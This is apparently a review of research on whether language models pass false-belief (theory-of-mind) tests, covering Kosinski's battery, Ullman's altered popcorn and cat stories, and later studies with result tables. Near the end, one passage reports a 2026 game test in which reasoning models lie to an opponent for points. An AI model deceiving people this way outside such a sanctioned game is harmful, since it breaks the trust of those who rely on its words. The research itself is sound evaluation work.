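The changes to the popcorn story concern what Sam can know about the bag. In one version, the bag is transparent, so anyone can see the popcorn. In another, Sam looks at the label but cannot read. In a third, a friend has told Sam that the bag has popcorn in it and that she should ignore the label, and Sam believes the friend. In the most extreme version, Sam herself fills the bag, writes the "chocolate" label and then reads it.

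In one version of the cat story, Ullman replaced the basket and box with a glass chest and a transparent plastic box. In a second, the cat sits on the containers instead of in them, and John looks around the room when he returns. In a third, Mark calls John to say he is going to move the cat, and John believes him. In the last version, both men return to the room, and the question is about Mark, who moved the cat.

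In the table, the "old answer" is the one that was correct in Kosinski's original. For the bag story, the old answer is "chocolate" and the "new answer" is "popcorn". For the cat story, the old answer is the place where John put the cat, and the new answer is the place where the cat is now.

| Story | Direct prompt: old answer | Indirect prompt: old answer | Indirect prompt: new answer |
|---|---|---|---|
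| Popcorn, original (old answer correct) | 99% | 82% | 14% |
| The bag is transparent | 95% | 36% | 58% |
| Sam cannot read | 98% | 78% | 15% |
| A trusted friend has told Sam about the popcorn | 97% | 81% | 13% |
| Sam filled and labelled the bag herself | 87% | 63% | 35% |
| Cat, original (old answer correct) | 98% | 98% | 0% |
| The containers are transparent | 94% | 90% | 2% |
| The cat is on the containers, not in them | 97% | 74% | 25% |
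| Mark tells John about the move | 97% | 94% | 3% |
| The question is about Mark | 99% | 54% | 43% |

The model favored the old answer after all eight direct prompts and seven of the eight indirect ones. In the story where Sam cannot read, "popcorn" would not be right either, because she cannot know what is in the bag. The model's error there was to treat it as nearly certain that she believes the bag contains chocolate.

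The exception is the transparent bag, where the model completed the indirect prompt correctly with "popcorn". An earlier version of the paper had reported a failure on this prompt too. Ullman traced the discrepancy to a double space before the words "Sam finds the bag". The extra space raised the probability of "chocolate" from 36 to 53 percent, which changed the model's answer. This supports his view that the model was brittle, but it also means that a typing error can change the answer when the probabilities are close. They are about as close in two of the failures, the indirect prompt about Mark and the one about the bag that Sam labelled herself. In the other thirteen results, the wrong answer leads by at least 49 percentage points.

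The model also seemed more sensitive to the changes after indirect prompts than after direct ones. No alteration lowered the probability of the old answer by more than 12 points after a direct prompt, but after an indirect prompt that probability fell by 46 points for the transparent bag, 44 for the question about Mark, 24 for the cat on the containers and 19 for the bag that Sam labelled herself. The comparison is approximate, because Ullman worded the indirect prompts slightly differently. If Kosinski was right that the words "she believes" can hint at a mistake, the most striking figures in Ullman's paper partly reflect that hint.

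Some sentences that Ullman kept from the originals also point towards the old answer. All four cat stories still end with a statement that John, or John and Mark, do not know what happened in the room while they were away. This is confusing after Mark's call, which gives John good reason to think the cat is in the box. In the story about Mark, the statement could suggest that something else happened after he left. All four popcorn stories end with Sam reading or looking at the label, and Ullman noticed that this order strongly affected the answers in the cases he tried.

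A model could therefore produce most of the answers in the table by following two rules. It would name the label if someone has just read it, and the starting place if a character does not know what happened. That would be a failure to follow the story, as Ullman claims. But a hurried human reader might make the same mistakes, and his paper includes no human answers for comparison.

Ullman mentions that the model also failed when John looked carefully around a room with transparent containers, when the cat's tail stuck out of an opaque box, and when John himself had asked Mark to move the cat. He did not list everything he tried or count the alterations that the model handled correctly, so his eight stories show that such failures exist but not how often they occur.

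### Can one failure outweigh many successes?

Ullman expected readers to object that a few odd failures should not outweigh many successes, and he answered with an example from arithmetic. If a machine correctly answers a hundred questions such as 5 × 5 and 3 × 7, then fails completely on 213 × 261, its average is above 99 percent, but nobody should conclude that it has learned to multiply. It may have memorised a table of answers, and only the failure distinguishes memorisation from a general method.

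Bayes' rule makes the reasoning explicit. Let B be the hypothesis that a model tracks beliefs and F the hypothesis that it follows a familiar pattern. After a test result,

odds of B against F = previous odds × p(result | B) / p(result | F).

If a belief-tracking model and a pattern-following model would both almost certainly pass the standard cat story, then one pass, or even forty, barely changes the odds that a model tracks beliefs. If a belief-tracking model would fail an altered story one time in ten and a pattern-following model nine times in ten, a single failure divides those odds by nine. Eight failures don't justify dividing by nine eight times, because the altered stories share most of their text and a model may fail several for the same reason.

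The argument depends on how rarely a model that really tracks beliefs would fail. The arithmetic example obscures this, since many people who understand multiplication would also get 213 × 261 wrong in their heads. Someone can fail a harder problem because of limited memory or attention, as well as because they lack a method.

Ullman also argued that researchers should start from a strong presumption that a model lacks theory of mind. People readily see minds where there are none, as when they see faces in clouds or attribute intentions to the wind, and they can easily make the same mistake with fluent text. This presumption affects how likely theory of mind seems before any test, but not how much a given failure should change that estimate.

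### Kosinski's reply

In later versions of his paper, Kosinski replied that he regarded failures on variants of two of the forty tasks as anecdotal. He also argued that failures cannot prove that an ability is absent, since a respondent can fail a test for many reasons. For instance, a model may fail the transparent-bag task only because it cannot infer what transparency implies.

The objection about the small sample is fair for general claims, since Ullman's results cannot show how text-davinci-003 would have done on altered versions of the other 38 stories. But Kosinski had devoted two of his three studies to the stories Ullman altered, and had interpreted the model's answers as signs that it followed Sam's and John's beliefs. Ullman's alterations directly test that interpretation. Kosinski's scoring was also all-or-nothing, so it gave a single failure much the same weight as Ullman did.

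Failures cannot prove that a model lacks theory of mind, but Ullman claimed only that it was probably missing. How strongly the failures support that claim depends on how likely a model with theory of mind would be to fail the same stories. The point about transparency therefore has some force. A model that can attribute beliefs but does not know that people recognise things they see through clear plastic will fail the transparent bag story about as often as a model that only follows patterns, so the failure is little evidence for either hypothesis. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, later found evidence for a gap of this kind, and *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that spelling out such implications resolves many of the errors on Ullman's stories.

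A failure to understand transparency cannot explain the model's other errors. Explaining those the same way would mean supposing that the model also did not understand illiteracy, a friend's advice, or the fact that people know what they have just put in a bag. Each gap is possible, but a model with all of them would lack much of what it needs to track beliefs. The explanation is doubtful even for the transparent bag, because the model gave "popcorn" as the likeliest answer to the indirect prompt and so made some use of the clear plastic.

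A better defence would draw on research with children. Psychologists have described a "true belief error" in four- to six-year-olds, in which children who pass false-belief tasks go wrong when the character's belief is correct. Kosinski cites two papers on it. If these children nevertheless have some understanding of belief, then assuming too readily that a character is mistaken does not by itself show that a language model has none. But the error makes a pass on the standard stories alone weak evidence of such understanding, in children as well as in models.

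Kosinski responded more practically by including true-belief controls in his revised battery, several of which resemble Ullman's alterations. He also conceded that some correct answers in his study probably came from stories in the training data, chance or unknown patterns in language. He still held that other answers could reflect real tracking of the characters' beliefs.

### The dilemma about the tests

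Kosinski's early remarks about what the models' success meant for research on people left psychologists to conclude either that the models have theory of mind or that the standard tests do not measure it.

Ullman first answered that the models did not pass, so the choice did not arise. But he expected future models to succeed, perhaps even on his altered stories, and argued that the choice would be a false one even then. A test can be valid for people without being valid for machines, because people judge minds by what produced the behaviour as well as by the behaviour itself. For example, ignoring "have a nice day" is rude when a person says it, but not when it is a recording triggered by a motion sensor. Children receive far less language than these models, and there is reason to think they are built differently, so the same correct answer can justify different conclusions about the two.

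This answer removes the dilemma, but a sceptic who would not be persuaded by a perfect score has to name some evidence that would be persuasive. Ullman's reasoning suggests that this evidence would have to concern the process inside the model, which outsiders could not inspect in text-davinci-003. He also declined to publish a systematic set of altered stories, because developers could train on it and the next model's success would then reveal little. He does suggest ways to make such stories (change what a character can see, add trusted testimony, ask about every person in the plot), and he apologises in a footnote for probably spoiling some of them already.

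Kosinski approached the same question through the philosopher John Searle's "Chinese room", in which a person who knows no Chinese answers Chinese messages by following written instructions. Searle concluded that a computer running a program does not understand language either. Kosinski imagined replacing every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain with a tiny such room that reproduced the neuron's behaviour exactly. None of the operators would understand Chinese, but Kosinski would credit the complete replica with understanding and theory of mind. He reasoned that if a single room lacks these and the whole brain has them, they must appear somewhere in between. He left readers to decide whether current models have reached that point, and added that the difference between having theory of mind and behaving as if one had it becomes largely meaningless in practice.

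The thought experiment supports the claim that a machine can, in principle, have any human mental ability, which Ullman already accepts. It does not help decide whether text-davinci-003 had this one. The replica is credited with mental abilities because it copies the brain's inner workings, neuron by neuron, whereas the false-belief tasks are used to compare only answers.

### What the altered stories cannot say about the gain

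Ullman tested only the best-performing model because he expected weaker ones to fail as well. He did not check this, and it may be wrong. A model that ignores Sam and always names the real contents of the bag would be right when the bag is transparent, when a friend has told Sam about the popcorn and when she filled the bag herself, just as it would be on Kosinski's controls. Text-davinci-001 might therefore have done better than text-davinci-003 on some of the altered stories while understanding less.

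The missing results would help explain the improvement from one release to the next. If later models had become better at tracking beliefs, their scores should have risen on both the original and the altered stories. If they had mainly learned the usual plot, their scores should have risen on the originals but stayed low, or even fallen, on the altered ones. Ullman tested only one model, so the data cannot separate these possibilities or show how much of the gain came from recognising a pattern.

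Ullman's altered stories also cannot show where a learned pattern came from. The transparent-bag story is close to a test for explicit training that Pang and colleagues proposed two years later, inspired by an experiment on whether chimpanzees can infer what a competitor sees. Text-davinci-003 failed the story on the direct prompt, which by their reasoning suggests explicit training. But Ullman suggested that repeated exposure to Sally–Anne stories in training could make a model expect the usual answer. The base model, code-davinci-002, might therefore have learned the pattern during pretraining, before instruction tuning. Testing it on the same stories would have helped determine whether it had.

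Tuning could also have made the failures worse. In ordinary conversation, people mention things because they matter, and a model tuned to be cooperative may treat a label as important because the story mentions it. Jennifer Hu, Felix Sosa and Ullman discuss this possibility, which other researchers had raised, in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*. If models do this, instruction tuning could raise a model's score on the standard popcorn story, where the label determines Sam's belief, and lower it on the altered ones, where the label is a distraction.

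### Matching answers and matching the computation

Hu, Sosa and Ullman trace much of the disagreement to two meanings of "having" theory of mind. A person who sees someone take an action A infers a mental state M through a mental process f, so that f(A) = M. A model given the same A produces its own answer M′ by its own process f′. Researchers can ask whether the answers match (M = M′) or whether the computations do (f = f′). Some apply an even stricter standard, which requires the shared computation to be a theory, meaning an internal account of how beliefs and desires cause actions, which the observer runs in reverse to work out the beliefs.

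A model that meets the strictest of the three standards also meets the other two, but a model can match people's answers without sharing their computation. The paper compares this to a robot programmed to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. The robot would pass the mirror test, which psychologists use to find out whether children and animals recognise their own reflection. Nobody would have to conclude that the robot recognises itself, or that the test is useless for children. This generalises Ullman's earlier answer to the dilemma.

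On this account, Kosinski's results are mainly evidence about answers, and Ullman's altered stories are an attempt to learn about the computation. Hu, Sosa and Ullman say that both sides can be right, depending on the definition. That is a little too generous to both, because Ullman's stories also measure answers. If people would say "popcorn" where the model says "chocolate", the model has also failed to match their behaviour. The two sides therefore also disagree about how wide a range of stories a model must handle before its answers count as matching people's.

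Settling that requires knowing how people answer the altered stories. The 2025 review qualifies Ullman's original view that his alterations are trivial for anyone with theory of mind. It cites a finding from *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* that people also do worse on altered stories of this kind, though the models did significantly worse than the people. Each added detail brings other demands, such as reasoning about materials or keeping more facts in mind, and a respondent can fail because of these. Hu, Sosa and Ullman recommend stating such demands openly, adding controls for them and measuring human performance instead of assuming it is perfect.

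They also recommend using open models that stay fixed during testing. A company that keeps updating a closed model can train it on published failures, and the model may then pass the same stories without any change in its general method. Ullman's results for text-davinci-003 are largely unaffected by this problem, because OpenAI released the model before he published the stories, but it could affect the results of later closed models. To find the origin of the ability, the researchers propose checking whether it appears during pretraining or only after tuning, which requires access to the model at both stages.

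## Larger tests with altered stories, 2023 to 2026

Ullman showed that altered stories could mislead text-davinci-003, but not how often they do so or whether later models do better. Larger studies have since found the same weakness in models released after GPT-3.5. In a 2023 test, GPT-4 answered nearly all of Kosinski's stories about moved objects correctly, but failed every story in two groups of altered versions. By early 2026, models trained to reason before answering could handle most of the changes that had misled text-davinci-003, but they still failed on two kinds of altered story that many people also get wrong.

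### More stories and more models

In *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023) tested 15 models on six datasets about mental states. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up subtle hints from its owner. Four of the models came from OpenAI (text-davinci-002, text-davinci-003, gpt-3.5-turbo and GPT-4), six from Google's open Flan family and five from AI21.

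One of the datasets extends Kosinski's battery. Shapira and colleagues kept his false-belief stories and wrote up to four altered versions of each, following Ullman's patterns. They also added true-belief versions of the unexpected contents stories, in which the label is correct. The dataset has 110 unexpected contents stories and 73 unexpected transfer stories. OpenAI's models chose from a list of answers at temperature 0, after one worked example from another dataset. Each score is the average for two questions, one that mentions the character's belief and one that asks about it indirectly.

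| Unexpected transfer story | text-davinci-002 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Kosinski's original (false belief) | lower than GPT-4 | 97.5% |
| Someone tells the character about the move | lower than GPT-4 | 83.3% |
| The question is about the person who moved the object | 93.8% | 68.8% |
| The containers are transparent | 66.7% | 0% |
| The object is on the containers, not in them | 71.4% | 0% |

Later models scored higher than earlier ones on the original stories but lower on three of the four altered versions, as we would expect if they had mainly learned the usual plot. But they improved on the fourth, in which someone tells the character about the move.

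The older model could have scored higher without understanding the altered stories any better. As on most of Kosinski's controls, a model that ignores the character and names the real location would get full marks, and one that guesses would get about half. With only about 13 altered stories of each kind, scores of 67 and 71 percent are not clearly better than guessing. GPT-4's zeros cannot come from guessing. Some may come from the answer format, because GPT-4 and gpt-3.5-turbo sometimes replied "both" or "none of the above", which counted as wrong. GPT-4's other answers on those stories must all have been the standard false-belief answer.

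gpt-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 also did better than earlier models on the original unexpected contents stories. They did worse than on the originals when the character could not read the label or had written it herself. Nearly all the OpenAI models did well on the true-belief versions, but this is weak evidence of understanding, because if a bottle of beer is labelled "beer", a model can name either the label or the contents and be right.

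Shapira and colleagues also compared Kosinski's stories with thirty from ToMi, an older set of computer-generated stories in which objects move and characters come and go. They rewrote ToMi's questions as unfinished sentences to match Kosinski's format. Excluding questions about what one character thinks another believes, text-davinci-003 scored 87 percent on Kosinski's stories and 21 percent on ToMi's. GPT-4 fell from 87 to 52 percent and gpt-3.5-turbo from 65 to 48. They concluded that the models had relied on patterns in the Sally–Anne story. But scores this low suggest that a story counted as correct only if the model answered every question about it correctly. If so, part of the drop could come from ToMi having more questions per story. ToMi's stories also contain irrelevant movements that make them harder to follow.

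No model did well on all six datasets. The largest Flan-T5 model reached 96 percent on short scenes with animated shapes, while GPT-4 scored 27 percent on stories about social blunders, less than it would have scored by always giving the most common answer. Shapira and colleagues argued that a model that fails even one theory-of-mind task does not have theory of mind in general.

They proposed two main reasons for the failures on altered stories. The first is a bias that would arise in pretraining. People seldom write down what is obvious, and a character who is right about everything makes for a dull story, so a model trained on their text may be biased toward predicting surprises. The second, which Hu, Sosa and Ullman later took up, is that models tuned to be cooperative may give too much weight to the label. The decline after text-davinci-002 fits this second explanation, since OpenAI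 introduced RLHF with the next model, but other things changed too. Comparing base and instruction-tuned models would help separate the two explanations. Shapira and colleagues tested both kinds from AI21, but they broke down the results by alteration only for OpenAI's models, all of which were instruction-tuned.

### The missing step in the transparent-container story

A model can fail the transparent-container story even if it takes the character into account. Suppose Anna finds a transparent container of ice cream labelled "jam" and reads the label. To work out what she believes, a reader has to infer that the contents are visible, that she looks at the container when she reads the label, that she recognizes what she sees, and that she trusts her eyes over the label. A model that misses any of these inferences may answer "jam".

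Pi and colleagues tested the steps by adding them to the story one at a time. Spelling out a step should make little difference if a model only recognizes a familiar plot and names the label. If the model can track Anna's belief but misses one of the steps, adding that step should lead it to the right answer.

They tested gpt-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 on 14 transparent-container stories from Shapira and colleagues' dataset. Each model answered each version of a story twenty times at temperature 1, choosing between two words, so random guessing would be correct 50 percent of the time. The last two rows of the table come from follow-up tests on GPT-4 alone, run after OpenAI had withdrawn the version of gpt-3.5-turbo they had used.

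| Change to the transparent-container story | gpt-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 20% |
| "See-through" replaces "transparent" | 19% | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside the container | 19% | 20% |
| She looks carefully at the container, then reads the label | 33% | 36% |
| She reads the label, then looks at the container | 37% | 40% |
| She reads the label, looks and recognizes what is inside | 54% | 90% |
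| She reads the label, looks and recognizes what it says | not tested | 27% |
| She reads the label, looks and visualizes what is inside | not tested | 56% |

Stating that people can see through the container did not help either model. This counts against Kosinski's suggestion that models fail because they cannot infer what transparency implies, at least as a full explanation. Accuracy improved when the story mentioned that the character looked at the container, but it stayed below chance. GPT-4 overcame the problem only when the story added that she recognized the contents.

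The follow-up tests rule out two simpler explanations. One is that the added sentence helps by putting more words between the label and the answer, but a sentence of the same length about recognizing the label raised GPT-4's accuracy to only 27 percent. The other is that the word "recognizes" helps by drawing attention to the character's mind, but "visualizes" also does this and gave 56 percent. "Visualizes" is an imperfect control, though, because people can visualize something they only imagine.

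Pi and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 does more than match superficial patterns, because the modified stories were no closer to Kosinski's originals than the stories it had failed. GPT-4 must at least have been able to disregard the label when the story gave it a reason to. But the sentence that helped it succeed nearly gives away the answer. A model could follow the simple rule that a character believes whatever she has just recognized and still be poor at working out beliefs from events.

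The study therefore does not completely separate common sense from belief tracking. Supplying the fact that people can see through clear plastic made no difference, but that fact is about materials. The fact that people know what they have looked at is about minds, and Pi and colleagues regard it as arguably a crucial part of theory of mind. GPT-4 had some of this knowledge, since it usually answered correctly in Kosinski's control, where Sam looks inside the bag before reading the label. It may have connected knowing a container's contents with looking inside it, but not with looking at a transparent container from outside.

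GPT-3.5-turbo reached only 54 percent even with the fullest version of the story, so it probably had other gaps. The experiment covers only one of Ullman's alterations and doesn't explain the failures on the others.

### How people answer the altered stories

In his critique, Ullman assumed that these changes would be trivial for anyone with theory of mind. A reviewer's objection led to the first large test of this assumption. James Strachan and colleagues had submitted a comparison of GPT models and people to *Nature Human Behaviour*, and all its false-belief stories followed the standard plot. According to the published *Peer Review Information*, a reviewer asked for stories that a model could not pass by matching patterns.

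In the reviewer's example, Anna leaves her purse with Beth, with concert tickets in the side pocket. Beth thinks about taking the tickets out while Anna is away, but moves them to the front pocket only after Anna returns. GPT-4 answered that Anna would look in the side pocket. The reviewer suspected that developmental psychologists would make the same mistake if they had read too many Sally–Anne tasks and were skimming.

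Strachan and colleagues responded by testing Ullman's changes on people as well as models. In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, had answered the standard false-belief stories perfectly. The researchers then wrote five versions of each of three unexpected transfer stories, one standard and four altered. About 50 people answered each of the 15 stories, 757 people in all, each seeing only one. Each model answered each story 15 times in separate chats.

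In one story, Mia moves Lucy's carton of orange juice from a cupboard to the fridge while Lucy is at school, and the question is where Lucy will look for it. The four alterations are the ones Ullman made to the cat story.

Both GPT models failed when the containers were transparent, when the carton stood on the furniture instead of in it, and when Mia phoned Lucy about the move. Llama 2 did similarly badly, though it consistently gave the right answer when the question was about Mia instead of Lucy. People also failed when the containers were transparent and when the carton was on the furniture, often saying that Lucy would look where she had left the juice. They did better when Mia phoned Lucy and when the question was about Mia.

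Strachan and colleagues noticed that the versions people failed differ from those they passed in when Lucy can learn about the move. When Mia phones, Lucy learns about it before she comes home. When the juice is in plain view, she can learn where it is only after entering the kitchen, and the reader has to update her belief at that point. Some of the people's answers may not be mistakes, since someone who wants orange juice may well walk to the cupboard where she left it before looking around. The altered stories, like Ullman's, also still say that Lucy does not know what happened while she was away, which makes this reading more natural.

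These results weaken part of Ullman's case. If people often say that Lucy will look in the transparent box where she left the juice, the same answer from a model does not show that it lacks an ability people have. Shapira and colleagues' criterion, that a single failed task rules out theory of mind in general, would rule it out for many of these people too. In their reply to the reviewers, Strachan and colleagues warned against confusing what people "ought to" find trivial with what they actually find trivial.

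The phone call remains a problem for the models, since people could use the information and the GPT models could not. The evidence is mixed, though, because GPT-4 scored 83 percent on Shapira and colleagues' stories in which the character is told about the move. They showed GPT-4 a worked example and had it choose from listed answers, while Strachan and colleagues let it reply freely in a chat. The difference in results may come from how the researchers asked the question.

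The human results cover only stories about moved objects. Pi and colleagues cite them as evidence that people also struggle with a transparent container and a misleading label, but Strachan and colleagues did not test people on that story, or on the versions where the character cannot read or wrote the label herself. Few people would probably expect Sam to believe a false label she wrote herself, so text-davinci-003's error on that version still looks like a real difference from people.

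### Models that reason before answering

More recent models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Developers train them through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards the model when a program confirms that its answer is correct, for example in mathematics. de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, asked whether such models cope better with altered stories.

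The researchers tested GPT-5 at a high reasoning setting, DeepSeek R1, Grok-3-mini and Claude. Only Claude's reasoning could be turned off, so they tested it with and without reasoning. Because Ullman's stories may have been in the newer models' training data, the researchers wrote new ones based on the same changes. A response earned full credit if both the answer and the reasoning were correct, and half credit if the reasoning was close to correct or the model changed its answer when questioned. The table shows the average score for the two questions about each story.

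| Story | Claude, reasoning | Claude, no reasoning | GPT-5 | DeepSeek R1 | Grok-3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| See-through box with a false label | 100% | 50% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| The character cannot read a road sign | 100% | 75% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| A trusted friend says what is in the box | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% | 100% |
| The character wrote the false label himself | 100% | 50% | 75% | 100% | 75% |
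| A flower moves between transparent containers | 0% | 0% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| A flower moves from on a chest to on a suitcase | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The character hears about the move by phone | 100% | 75% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Excluding the two flower stories that nearly every model failed, Claude scored 100 percent with reasoning and 70 percent without. The other three models scored between 85 and 90 percent. These are large improvements on text-davinci-003, which favoured the old answer on almost all of Ullman's prompts. However, the test is small, with only two questions per story, and the wording caused some of the errors. One question states that Jake is delighted to find a box and asks whether this is true. DeepSeek R1 wavered between answers because it took the statement as a fact in the story.

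De Haan and colleagues argue that reasoning makes models more likely to find answers they could already reach, but doesn't give them a new ability to understand minds. They cite a 2025 study by Yang Yue and colleagues, which found that training a model to reason helps it find correct answers more efficiently, but only on problems its base model could already solve given enough attempts. Their own example is a story they gave to Claude without reasoning, in which Jake puts toys in a shoebox and labels it "nike shoes". Claude first answered that Jake believes the box contains shoes, because the label would override his memory. When the researchers asked "Why?", it reversed its answer and explained that Jake had just packed the toys himself.

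This shows that Claude could produce the right explanation without extended reasoning, but the question "Why?" may have helped. The second reply began with "You're right to question this!", so the question seems to have served as a sign that the first answer was wrong. De Haan and colleagues also acknowledge that Claude with reasoning turned off is not a base model. They propose comparing DeepSeek R1 with its base model, which would test their explanation more directly.

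The two stories that the models failed involve the same changes that people failed in Strachan and colleagues' study. De Haan and colleagues suggest that a reader has to picture the scene to see that the flower is in plain view, which people do naturally and language models cannot. The human errors count against this explanation, because people can picture a kitchen and still say that Lucy will look where she left the juice. In the earlier versions by Ullman and by Strachan and colleagues, the character also looks around the room. In the story with the flower on the suitcase, Adu only comes in, so the chest, where he left the flower, is a reasonable answer to the prompt "Adu will look for the flower on the".

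The zeros are therefore poor evidence that current models understand beliefs less well than people do. Claude's reasoning still suggests that it relied on a familiar plot. It listed the events correctly, called the story a "classic false belief task" and concluded that Adu would look where he had left the flower, without considering what he could see.

A larger set of results raises more doubt about whether reasoning makes models robust. De Haan and colleagues reprint scores that Hyunwoo Kim and colleagues published in 2025 for a reworded version of ToMi, reported separately for false and true beliefs. GPT-4o is the only model in the table below that was not trained to reason before answering. The others are OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini, some at different levels of reasoning effort, and DeepSeek R1.

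| Model | False-belief questions | True-belief questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5% | 80.5% | 59.5% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 62.5% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5% | 28.5% | 64.0% |
| o1-preview | 100% | 36.0% | 68.0% |
| o1, high effort | 97.0% | 49.0% | 73.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77.0% | 59.5% | 68.3% |

More reasoning made o3-mini almost perfect on false beliefs and much worse on true ones, leaving its average unchanged. It had become more likely to treat characters as mistaken, the same error that Ullman's stories exposed in text-davinci-003. A test with only false-belief stories would have shown a large improvement. The o1 model, by contrast, did better on true beliefs at high effort (49 percent) than at low effort (37 percent).

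De Haan and colleagues put more weight on FANToM, a test about conversations in which some participants miss part of what is said. On its strictest measure, which requires a model to answer every question in a set correctly, o1-preview scored 44 percent and GPT-4o 11 percent. They attribute the gap to greater consistency. DeepSeek R1 also did well, with 38 percent, but o3-mini never exceeded 2 percent, so reasoning alone does not produce the gain.

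Other studies from 2026 disagree about whether reasoning helps. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) compared reasoning and non-reasoning models on theory-of-mind tasks and found no consistent advantage for the reasoning models. Long reasoning could make their answers worse, and they sometimes matched the answer options to the story instead of working out what the character believed.

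*Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (2026) found an overall advantage for reasoning models in a test that required them to act on what others believed, rather than answer questions about a story. Earlier work cited in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* had found that GPT-4 could track beliefs in social scenarios but struggled to choose the right action. In the 2026 test, a model could give up half a point to lie to an opponent, which was worth doing only if the opponent believed the truth. Reasoning models were much better at lying in that case and saying nothing when the opponent was already mistaken. Their advantage was also especially large when they needed to withhold information. However, adding descriptive text to the scenarios sometimes led them to confuse themselves while reasoning.

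## Trott and colleagues: one false-belief test across GPT-3 sizes and versions

Kosinski's first battery had no true-belief stories, and his series of models probably didn't include the largest base GPT-3 model. Trott, Jones and colleagues (2022) had included both in an earlier study, *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?* They wrote new stories about moved objects, each with a true-belief version, gave them to people and to GPT-3, and compared base models with instruction-tuned ones. The tuned model text-davinci-002 scored 13 percentage points higher than the base model davinci. In Kosinski's February 2023 results, text-davinci-002 scored about 40 points higher than its predecessor.

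The researchers, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, mainly wanted to understand how people come to reason about beliefs. Psychologists disagree about how much of this ability is innate and how much children learn, partly from language. Children hear verbs such as "know" and "believe", take part in conversations, and learn to understand sentences such as "Mary thought that Fred went to the movies", which can be true even if Fred stayed at home. A language model learns only from text, so if it can answer false-belief questions, text contains enough information to learn that behaviour, whether or not children learn it that way.

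### Twelve scenarios in sixteen versions

All twelve scenarios are unexpected transfer tasks. In one, Sean finishes reading, puts his book in a box and picks up a sweater from a basket. Anna comes in, and Sean goes to the kitchen for something to eat. While he is away, Anna moves the book from the box to the basket. Sean then returns and wants to go on reading. The passage ends with an unfinished sentence about Sean, and the model or the person supplies the last word.

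Trott and colleagues call the box the start location and the basket the end location. They varied four features of each scenario independently.

| Feature | One setting | Other setting |
|---|---|---|
| What Sean knows | he is away when Anna moves the book (false belief) | he is present when she moves it (true belief) |
| Final sentence | "Sean thinks the book is in the" | "Sean goes to get the book from the" |
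| Place mentioned first | box | basket |
| Place mentioned last | box | basket |

Four features with two settings each give 2⁴ = 16 versions of each scenario, or 192 passages across the 12 scenarios. Every passage names each place exactly twice, so a model can't find the answer by counting mentions. The sweater has no role in the plot and is included only so that the basket can be mentioned a second time.

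Because half of the passages are true-belief ones, simple rules do badly. A model gets exactly 96 of the 192 passages right if it always names the start location, the end location, the place mentioned first or the place mentioned last, or if it simply prefers the word "box". Kosinski's first battery lacked this safeguard.

A model could still pass the test by following a simple rule. Each passage has to indicate whether Sean was there for the move, so a model could name the start location whenever the text mentions that someone was away. It would get every passage right without any grasp of what Sean knows. Trott and colleagues acknowledge that a model might be using some such clue, and they compare the problem to a long dispute about chimpanzees. The philosopher Marta Halina proposed testing how animals respond to closed eyes, turned heads and opaque barriers, which look different but all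 prevent someone from seeing. An animal that treats them alike is probably responding to what they have in common. Trott and colleagues recommend the same approach for language models, although their own passages use only presence and absence.

In *Comparing Humans and Large Language Models on an Experimental Protocol Inventory*, Jones, Trott and Bergen (2024) later combined these passages with five other theory-of-mind experiments. Language models matched people on several of the six experiments but made systematic errors on others, especially when they had to interpret a remark in light of what the speaker knew.

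### Log-odds and accuracy

The main measure compares the probabilities a model gives to the two places as the last word of the passage:

log-odds = log p(start) − log p(end).

If a place name has several tokens, the researchers sum the tokens' log probabilities. A positive log-odds value means that the start location is more probable, and a negative value means that the end location is.

Suppose a model gives "box" a probability of 40 percent and "basket" 20 percent when Sean is away. The log-odds are log(0.40/0.20), or about 0.69 with natural logarithms. If Sean instead stays and watches the move, and the model gives "box" 33 percent and "basket" 30 percent, the log-odds fall to about 0.10. This change is in the right direction, since Sean now has reason to look in the basket. But the log-odds are still above zero, so the model would still wrongly answer "box".

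This invented model is sensitive to what Sean knows, yet it gets only one of the two passages right, no better than guessing. Trott and colleagues therefore measured GPT-3's sensitivity and accuracy separately. To test sensitivity, they used an analysis they had registered in advance. They fitted a regression to the log-odds for all 192 passages and checked whether the fit improved when they added a variable for whether the character saw the move, after accounting for the wording of the last sentence and the order of the places. To measure accuracy, they counted a response as correct if GPT-3 gave the higher probability to the start location in a false-belief passage or to the end location in a true-belief passage.

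The comparison across GPT-3 models uses accuracy, which can hide gradual progress that log-odds can show. A small model that scored at chance may already have had log-odds that shifted slightly toward the correct answers.

### How people and text-davinci-002 did

For the human baseline, 1,156 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, each read one passage for a dollar. The final sentence appeared on a new page, where they filled in the missing word. They then said where the object had really been at the beginning and end of the story. The researchers excluded 513 people who got either of these questions wrong, 13 non-native English speakers, and 17 people who named some other place. Of the remaining 613, 82.7 percent completed the sentence correctly.

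Text-davinci-002 scored 74.5 percent (143 of 192 passages) when the researchers compared probabilities and 73.4 percent (141 passages) when it generated the word itself. Its log-odds also differed reliably between false-belief and true-belief passages (χ² = 18.6, p < 0.001).

The comparison somewhat favors people, because it excludes the more than 40 percent of participants who failed a factual question but counts the model's answers to all 192 passages. On the other hand, the model had access to the whole passage when it answered, while people had to rely on memory. Even the people who had the facts right gave the wrong answer about one time in six, so human-like performance does not require a perfect score.

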